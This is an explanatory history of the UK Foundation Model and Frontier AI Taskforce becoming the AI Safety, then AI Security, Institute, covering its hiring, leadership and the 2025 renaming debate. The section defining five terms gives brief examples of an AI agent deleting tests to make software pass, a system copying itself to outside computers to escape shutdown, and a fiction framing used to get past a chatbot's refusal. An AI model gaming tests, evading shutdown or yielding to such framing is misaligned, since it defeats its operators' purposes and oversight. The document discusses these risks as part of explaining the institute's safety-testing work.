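# From the UK Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

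## How a temporary taskforce became a permanent institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation in the British government. Its staff test the most capable artificial intelligence systems, often before the public can use them, study the dangers they may bring, and report to ministers. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and a chair from the technology industry, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. Other governments have followed its example, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

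### A taskforce for foundation models

The government's original aim was to give Britain a stake in foundation models, rather than to address AI safety. Foundation models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, images or other data so that they can do many different tasks. The best-known kind are the large language models behind ChatGPT. In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts, sent ministers a memo urging rapid action to build national capability in the technology. It repeated the case in *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023).

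In a March 2023 update to its foreign and security strategy, the UK government announced a task force of officials and industry experts. It would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, with the job of helping to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". The announcement cited the chatbots ChatGPT and Google's Bard as proof of the technology's power but did not mention its risks.

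"Sovereign capability" here means having AI systems that the British state controls. Ian Hogarth, who became the taskforce's chair, later explained the idea using the example of taxpayers' data. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he asked whether a government that wants to run sensitive records through a language model should send them to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or to a system of its own.

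The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, gave the taskforce its funding and its name, the Foundation Model Taskforce. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it on the model of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of Covid vaccines. The £100 million was for AI infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. This was in addition to about £900 million for computing power. The announcement did mention safety this time, but mostly as a condition of growth, on the reasoning that businesses and the public would adopt these systems only if they trusted them.

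By June the taskforce's priorities had begun to shift. Sunak had promised to host the first global summit on AI safety, and when the government appointed Hogarth, an entrepreneur and technology investor, to lead the taskforce, it made safety research before the summit a key focus of the coming months. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* also reported that AI companies had agreed to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, a commitment that has remained important since.

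### The first change of name

On 7 September 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the new name referred to the few models that might do something no earlier model could. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) explained the change in its first progress report. AI systems that approach human skill at writing software could increase the threat of cyberattacks, and systems that get better at modelling biology could increase the threat of biological attacks. The taskforce argued that somebody neutral had to measure those abilities, "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". Twelve days later, ministers similarly told Parliament that the name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

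Officially, the taskforce still had three purposes. The trade association techUK listed them at the time in *Frontier AI Taskforce*: to research AI safety, to find new uses for AI in the public sector, and to strengthen the country's own capabilities. But members of the House of Lords noticed that one of the three was getting nearly all the attention.

When Baroness Harding questioned Hogarth on 12 September, she pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience because he was 11 weeks into the job and had more members to announce. She then asked whether the taskforce now dealt with risks rather than with opportunities for the UK. Hogarth answered "No, not at all" and called it "a sequencing challenge". National security risks came first because neglecting them could cause great harm, he said, and the rest would follow once the taskforce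 had a grip on them. Harding objected that he seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. He replied that the taskforce was bringing AI researchers together with the state's existing security experts, and that a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to do nothing.

According to the Communications and Digital Committee's record of the same hearing, Hogarth said he had so far spent the money mainly on hiring researchers, because the government could not judge a model's risks without people who knew how to work on one. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had led the AI Council's work on foundation models, thought the sum small for the attention it drew, comparing £100 million over five years with a national research budget of about £7 billion a year. He also wondered why work on security threats did not belong in the Ministry of Defence. He said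 a central group of specialists can absorb new technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of an organisation.

### Bletchley Park

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments, AI companies and researchers discussed the risks of the most powerful AI systems. On the second day, political leaders and the companies agreed to work together on safety testing, and Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as Britain's contribution.

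The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gave the new body the first task of quickly setting up ways to test the next year's models before their release. The institute would also test models after release, and the risks it was to examine ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. Britain announced testing partnerships with the United States and Singapore the same day, and it committed to hosting the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI risk.

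The taskforce became an institute with very little legal change. The UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) declared that from that day the taskforce was the institute, "a new institution established for the long-term". Hogarth remained chair, the advisory board stayed, and the research team became the core of the new staff. The list of purposes did change, as the institute took over safety research and evaluation, while the search for public-sector uses and the strengthening of national capability remained in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) as ordinary policy work.

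Seven weeks after Hogarth told the Lords that his organisation would turn to opportunities later, the government gave that work to somebody else. Ministers had conceived the taskforce as a route to sovereign AI, but it became permanent without that mission. The government instead gave it three functions, all concerned with risk: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out and fund basic safety research, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

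The government promised to fund the permanent institute only until the end of the decade, by repeating the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year if the institute could show it still needed the money. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year. The Budget of November 2026 added £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That money is for purposes that include testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so it does not show the institute's own budget.

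### Neither a regulator nor an independent agency

For most of its life, the institute was an ordinary part of DSIT. The Frontier AI Taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but it followed the usual government rules. The department's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, the department's ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury applied the same controls as elsewhere. The institute inherited these arrangements.

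The institute did not acquire the powers of a regulator. The 2023 policy paper stated that it would not set regulation, certify any system as "safe" or be responsible for a company's decision to release one. Ministers have continued to describe it as a research body. Asked in October 2025 about binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said it was committed to rigorous scientific research on the most serious emerging risks. The following April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defined its role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions. The institute cannot require a company to hand over a model and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe, it relies on developers' goodwill.

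A policy paper, not an Act of Parliament, created the institute, so ministers can rename or move it without passing a law, and they have done both. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, confirmed in a letter to a Commons committee chair that he had announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

The institute moved in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 July. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. A minister told the Lords more specifically that the institute would join the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of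 Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The Sovereign AI Unit, which is concerned with national capability as the 2023 taskforce once was, went to the business department instead.

In the same reorganisation, Burnham also created an "AI Taskforce" to run the government's AI strategy and look for gains in growth and public services. Its aims resemble those of the April 2023 taskforce, but it is a different organisation. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's appointment to separate posts in the new taskforce and the institute. The institute kept its name, and on 30 November it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which its directors wrote to him about the growing risks of AI.

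| Date | Name | Place in government | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | DSIT | Launch with £100 million |
| 7 September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | DSIT | First progress report |
| 2 November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | Bletchley Park summit |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | Munich Security Conference |
| July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Break-up of DSIT |
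| 30 November 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Letter to the prime minister; name still in use |

### Five terms

The institute's work turns on a handful of ideas that its documents tend to take for granted.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give a model a practice computer network with known weaknesses and record how far it breaks in without help. The result describes the model's ability and is not a pass or fail grade. The UK government acknowledged from the start that evaluations might not reveal the limits of what a system can do.

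Pre-deployment testing means doing this before the developer releases the model. A minister told the Lords that the institute had tested two models from the American company Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, before their launch. The exchange appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Safeguards are technical measures meant to stop people from misusing a model. One example is a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. If a user can get the same instructions by presenting the request as fiction, the safeguard is weak. Part of the institute's job is to find such weaknesses before malicious users do.

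Alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend, is a different problem because it can go wrong even when everyone involved means well. For example, a programmer might ask an AI agent to make some software pass its tests, and the agent might delete the tests, which follows the wording of the request but defeats its purpose.

Loss of control, the gravest of the five, means that AI systems act harmfully and people can no longer direct or stop them. An example would be a system that copied itself to outside computers before its operators could shut it down. In 2023 the UK government described this as "the most unlikely but extreme risk" on the institute's list. Official language has since become stronger. In the November 2026 statement from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without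 human control, which he called "a dangerous tipping point".

When the institute opened, the government defined AI safety much more broadly than AI security. In the 2023 policy paper, AI safety meant preventing harms of every sort, deliberate or accidental, from physical injury to social and economic damage, while AI security meant only protecting AI systems themselves against attack, disruption and theft. The institute's scope included both. Ministers put "security" into its name in 2025, but Kyle used the word in a different sense, to mean serious AI risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

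The September 2023 change of name reflected a turn towards risk that the work had already taken. When the name changed again that November, the organisation also lost some of its functions. Because these two cases differ, they don't show how far the work changed when "Safety" became "Security".

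## Whom the taskforce and the institute hired

When Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce in June 2023, only one of DSIT's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join the department that April. Hogarth needed to hire many more such researchers before the Bletchley summit in November, and AI companies could pay them more than the government could.

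He published four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024. In the first three, he measured his success by the total number of years his researchers had spent working on frontier AI.

### Years of experience as a measure

By 7 September, after 11 weeks, the team's total experience had passed 50 years. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, team members had worked at Google's DeepMind, Microsoft and three organisations that study the safety of advanced AI: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Seven weeks later the taskforce reported a total of 150 years and announced that it had tripled its research team's capacity. By January 2024 the total was 168 years, and Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, called it the organisation's "core KPI", or main performance measure.

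For an organisation short of expertise, this measure has an advantage over a headcount, which could suggest progress even if the government had quickly hired new graduates. The increase from three years in June to 150 in October is also large however the years are counted.

The total is a poor measure of most other things, though. Hogarth did not define a year of frontier experience in the reports, so a year spent training large models at a company may count the same as a year of theoretical work at a university. He also did not explain how he counted part-time staff, although his first research director kept a post at Oxford. Because the figure is a sum, a few veterans can raise it substantially. It also leaves out how long people will stay and how much testing they have done, so the "tripled" capacity of October 2023 was a tripling of experience.

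In February 2024 Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. If the 168 years belonged to those 23 people, they averaged about seven years each. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported over 30 in May and no longer gave a count of years. The institute's *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advertisement for a new director, reported about 200 staff, including over 100 technical staff, whom it described as the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security.

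| Date | Technical staff | Collective frontier experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | No figure | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | No figure | 150 years |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | No figure |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | No figure |

The taskforce also worked with outside organisations to gain skills its own staff did not yet have. One of the first was ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, assigned its work for the taskforce to Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit concerned with how the public can steer new technology, joined the taskforce on secondment to design tests of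 AI's social effects.

By the end of October 2023 the taskforce had 11 partners. They included the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research, RAND, Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, Apollo Research and OpenMined. Apollo was helping the taskforce study how people might lose control of AI systems. The number of partners had passed 20 by February 2024.

### The senior researchers and the advisory board

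Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, became the first research director. David Krueger, a Cambridge specialist in deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the summit and went back to academic work and advocacy after about six months.

Jade Leung and Rumman Chowdhury followed in October 2023. Leung came from OpenAI, where she had worked on how governments and companies should govern very advanced AI, and she was the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024. Chowdhury had led Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning. Baroness Harding had noted that the advisory board had no ethicist, and Chowdhury was the closest to one among the senior recruits. By February 2024, Chowdhury and the institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so she could concentrate on her other projects.

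Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, then took over the work on AI's effects on society as a research director. Hogarth announced his appointment in February 2024, on the same day as that of Geoffrey Irving, also as a research director. Irving had worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, had led a safety team at DeepMind, and was known for research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. When Hogarth was first hiring, a potential recruit had told him that he might get some good people but would probably never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving did not start work until April.

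The first advisory board had seven members. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, brought expertise in AI research. Three members held national security posts, which made security officials the largest group on the board well before the institute had "Security" in its name. They were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, represented the professions that would use AI. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was an investor who was also preparing the summit.

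### How a government department competed

Hogarth said the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", he wrote in October 2023. AI companies also offered researchers prestige and the chance to learn.

The ordinary hiring process was another obstacle. By law, the civil service must normally fill jobs through fair and open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), frontier AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. The commission, which regulates civil service appointments, can exempt a job from open competition. It confirmed in a letter to departments (Civil Service Commission, 2024) that they could make such exceptions themselves for up to two years, but only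 below Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service.

That was a problem for an employer that wanted to pay engineers at senior rates. In 2024 the institute asked the commission for help, and the two set up a pilot scheme of "class approvals", in which the commission approves in advance a type of job and a way of filling it. The institute can then hire people for those jobs without making a case for each one, provided that candidates pass several technical and behavioural interviews and the institute reports the appointments. The commission later extended the scheme to other organisations.

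The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people whom the institute hired under this system, with notification dates from April to October 2025. They include Benjamin Hilton, the head of alignment; Shahar Avin, a data scientist working on societal resilience; and four research or software engineers with no managerial title. Pay Band 2 is normally the rank of a director, but the list also includes people who reached it by salary rather than grade, so the institute was probably paying some of its engineers as much as directors. Its 2026 advert for a director offered £100,000 to £162,500, plus a pension contribution of nearly 29%.

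All 15 had 24-month temporary appointments. In its *Response* to questions about exceptions made since July 2024, DSIT acknowledged that many of its recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute, whose skills the civil service lacked. The arrangement let the government hire quickly, but much of the institute's senior expertise came from people on fixed terms.

Working conditions mattered in recruitment too. Hogarth wanted researchers in government to have the same resources as those at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The companies had promised access to their models, and the prime minister's data science team helped provide computing power. The taskforce also supported the launch of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with thousands of specialised AI chips. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute was advertising priority access to more than £1.5 billion of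 public computing resources. In May 2024 it had also announced an office in San Francisco, which would bring it closer to its American counterpart and let people work for the British government without leaving the centre of the AI industry.

Irving's account of his decision, *Why I joined AISI*, supports Hogarth's point about mission. He joined mainly because he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to see the risks clearly and be better able to coordinate on reducing them, and because he thought he could do more good in government, where very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. All but one of the many people he asked for advice favoured the institute.

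He was also uneasy about doing safety research inside an AI company, which he argued makes systems safer but also speeds up AI progress overall. He believed the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases, but he found this hard to live with day to day and described the move as "a personal relief". In TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving*, he said that companies under economic pressure could not easily put safety first even if they wanted to.

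### State capacity or a borrowed outlook

Supporters of this hiring argue that the government could not have built a testing organisation in any other way. There is good evidence for this, since the organisation started with one researcher and DSIT argued in its business case to the Civil Service Commission that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. In September 2023 Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying that AI was too complicated for anyone in government to get right, and he responded by bringing in people with the expertise to do so.

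In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, recorded after he left, Irving described what the government gains from having such people on its own staff. He recalled that institute staff could take their own research to another country's government together with findings from nonprofits such as METR and Apollo. Officials gave the combined work more attention than they would have given the nonprofits alone, because "sometimes governments only listen to governments". He also valued being close to national security staff, who knew things a company researcher would not.

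Much of this favourable testimony comes from people who took part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government at below private-sector salaries, but the evidence they link to is the commission's article about its own scheme. The growth in staff numbers is better established than the quality of the recruits, which outsiders can judge only from the institute's research.

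The objection is that recruits bring their former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers matter and how to study them. Harding's worry about a single-discipline team was an early version of this objection. If most of the staff come from a few companies and safety nonprofits, the government may mistake that community's priorities for a neutral account of the risks.

The early lists show how small that community was. Members of the research team had experience from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which were also partners of the taskforce. Christiano, an adviser, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, and ARC Evals was a partner. The taskforce also selected partly for attitude. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quotes an advert seeking engineers who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". That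 is reasonable to want in a public servant, but the advert would appeal most to people who already shared the taskforce's concerns.

Two people who worked at the institute have also worked for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. This movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major risk. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, Holness-Tofts helped write the original introductory course on effective altruism and built a headhunting tool for 80,000 Hours that led to more than 50 appointments in AI safety and governance. At the institute he led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, a £30 million research grants programme, and he then co-founded a nonprofit with Irving. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, had worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at the institute. He went on to the think tank GovAI and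 then to 80,000 Hours, where he now presents the podcast.

Irving's nonprofit is the most important case of people moving back. His *Reflections on AISI* (2026) called the institute his favourite job to date but announced that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research organisation. The organisation's founding announcement, *Sequent*, named as co-founders researchers from the institute's Alignment Team and staff of Timaeus, another alignment research group. They aimed to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They later renamed the organisation Resolution, and it received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promised pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though without the shares that the leading AI companies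 can give. The government, which had competed with AI companies for these researchers, now also competes with a well-funded nonprofit.

This evidence supports the claim that the institute is close to AI safety nonprofits better than the claim that it adopted the outlook of the AI companies. People move between the institute and the nonprofits in both directions. But Krueger returned to academic work, Irving started a nonprofit, and Reed went to a think tank, so none of the three went back to an AI company. Irving openly criticizes the companies' plans. He wants governments to slow AI development now, and he told Reed that many of the safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments. The institute's own findings were also unflattering to the industry. In May 2024 it reported that even basic tricks could get around the safeguards of the public models it had tested.

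Irving expects that AI far beyond human ability could arrive within two to three years. That forecast affects which research seems urgent, and many experts outside this community would dispute it. As chief scientist, he brought that view into government at a senior level. Judging whether it distorted the institute's work requires looking at what the institute chose to study, as well as where its staff had worked before.

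The government has some protection against more direct conflicts of interest. From 2023 it applied DSIT's usual conflict rules to everyone the taskforce appointed, along with the standard civil service rules on jobs officials take after leaving. These rules deal with personal gain and were never meant to ensure a range of opinion among researchers.

### The leaders of 2026

The first director, Ollie Ilott, was a career official who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth admired his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army engineer who managed the Manhattan Project. When DSIT promoted Ilott to interim director general for AI in autumn 2025, Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, took over as interim director.

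Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* treated Beaumont's appointment as confirmation of the institute's focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, went further and read it as a step away from safety. Both were outsiders interpreting a single appointment, and Beaumont stayed for less than a year. The head of GCHQ had already been advising the taskforce in 2023.

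In the June 2026 advert, the director and a chief research officer were to lead the institute as equals. The chief research officer would run the science, while the director handled policy, national security and operations. In August Henry de Zoete became director and Beaumont went back to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had founded the start-up Look After My Bills and advised the government on AI when it set up the institute.

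Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had been with the organisation from the beginning, although UKTN presented him as another new arrival. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce and later deputy director of the institute's Research Unit, where he led its technical research and evaluation teams. By the end of November the institute was calling de Zoete and Burnikell its directors.

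In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, made Leung his AI adviser in place of Clifford, and she began to divide her time between Downing Street and the institute (Markson 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The institute thus lost its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer within a few months.

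Leung also became security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, which is easy to confuse with the taskforce of 2023. Ilott directed that taskforce and now leads the new one as a director general, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for both.

The 2026 body, however, directs AI strategy rather than testing models. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, chairs the body and reports directly to the prime minister, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and attends Cabinet. The research team that Hogarth began building in 2023 stayed with the institute.

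## Three readings of the 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute in the same week that Britain and the United States refused to sign the main statement of an international AI summit. Commentators considered the two events together and came to opposite conclusions about what the new name meant.

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, but the French government had shifted the summit's emphasis from safety to investment and economic opportunity. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that companies had to present their safety plans in hotels around the city.

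JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. According to Axios (2025), he said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making growth good for workers.

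The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 countries signed the summit's statement. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. Kyle later played down the disagreement, telling ITN that Britain supported most of the text and had signed other agreements in Paris, Brooksl reported.

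The refusal is weak evidence of where the government was heading. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, *Fortune*, 2025) described Britain as "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. But the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks governments underrate the risks of advanced AI, was glad that neither Britain nor the US had signed. His *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) pointed out that the text left out Bletchley's warning about losing control of AI. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, RUSI, 2025) argued that the refusal, together with Britain's continued investment in the institute, could show a "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy".

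### What Kyle announced in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and, through a new criminal misuse team, the Home Office. That team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services.

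In the press release, Kyle said that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", but his department called the announcement a "reset" and the institute "revitalised". The department also wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Kyle gave loss of control a prominent place in his speech, although the press release did not mention it. He said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He warned that losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Anyone who read only the press release would have had good reason to think the institute had dropped the subject.

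Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, and made a written statement to Parliament. By then he had described the limits of the institute's work in several ways:

- In Munich he said that the staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and do not decide what counts as bias.
- In the letter, Kyle wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".
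- In the written statement, he said that its work "doesn't centre on" those subjects.

His words in Munich imply that the institute had not been doing any such work. The letter could mean that existing work was about to end, while the written statement is compatible with some of it continuing.

### The ministers' case

Kyle argued that the old name had misdescribed the organisation. He told ITN that in his six or seven months as technology secretary he had watched its staff examine what new models could contribute to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. He wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". In the written statement he said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, likewise said in the press release that it had focused on security from the start.

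Kyle also had a reason for leaving bias to others. The institute's staff are scientists, he said in Munich, "not politicians – nor should they be", and judging what counts as discrimination is partly a political matter. In his letter to Onwurah, he explained that the department would deal with bias through two other programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports ways to reduce bias that take account of how people use a system as well as how it works, and a programme on AI assurance helps organisations check the systems they adopt.

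Some outsiders agreed that the new name fitted the work. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought the old one had made people imagine an institute preoccupied with human extinction. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) wrote that the institute had in fact spent late 2024 testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for more immediate dangers. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, which favours faster adoption of AI, also saw continuity but regretted it. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti argued for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people use the technology.

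The early record, from the taskforce's first report to the security officials on its advisory board, supports ministers on emphasis.

But "always" is too strong. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak's original remit for the institute included bias and misinformation. Meyer reports that the institute had also invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. Kyle's milder claim, that the work did not centre on bias, is much easier to defend than saying the institute had never looked into it.

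### A retreat from harms to the public

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, made the fullest case against the change. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, accepted that protecting national security is an essential duty and praised the quick action on criminal misuse. Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports at length his complaint that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's scope. He also saw a continuing need to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment, and was unsure who would now do that work.

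Birtwistle and Kyle both cited the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts that Britain had commissioned at Bletchley. Kyle used it to warn that danger might come from AI models themselves. Birtwistle pointed out that the report also describes harms from bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as well established. He told The Independent that biased systems had already caused scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms.

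Kyle's letter only partly answers Birtwistle's question about who would do the work. Helping organisations make their own systems fairer is different from testing the frontier models that many of those systems depend on. Although MacCarthy welcomed the new name, he argued that bias has to be dealt with in the model and that any institute that tests AI should assess it for bias.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry, also objected, but the statement by its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), did not discuss bias. Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work for the taskforce in 2023, took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the military use of frontier AI. She considered this dangerous because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the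 idea that the institute might study these problems, but feared that it would check the systems superficially and give them "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted safety evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

Changes to the institute's website seemed to support the critics. Politico compared the old and new text and found that "societal resilience" had replaced "societal impacts" among the reasons for evaluating models. The new text also dropped references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare", and replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". Tech Brew (2025) reported Politico's observation that the new wording matched themes in Vance's speech. The edits are good evidence that the institute wanted to present itself differently, but they don't show whether any researcher stopped a project.

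Nine months later, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa (2025) argued that the change went well beyond presentation. Rachovitsa wrote that the British institute and its American counterpart now focused only on security risks, and that the two governments were erasing the vocabulary of AI safety. The governments had even proposed renaming the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but the network rejected the new name.

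Rachovitsa's evidence on social harms is stronger than her claim that only security remained. She defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors. Kyle used "security" more broadly, and the loss of control he warned about in Munich would fall outside her definition. She also notes that Britain helped lead the network's last two joint testing exercises, which the United States did not join, so the two governments were not acting together on everything.

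*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds a concern about democratic legitimacy. Ministers created the institute without legislation, and by the paper's count its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The paper argues that the renaming removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and gave people affected by AI fewer ways to challenge it. That loss would matter even if the institute had never done much research on bias, because people could at least have asked why it hadn't.

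### A safer name for work on catastrophic risk

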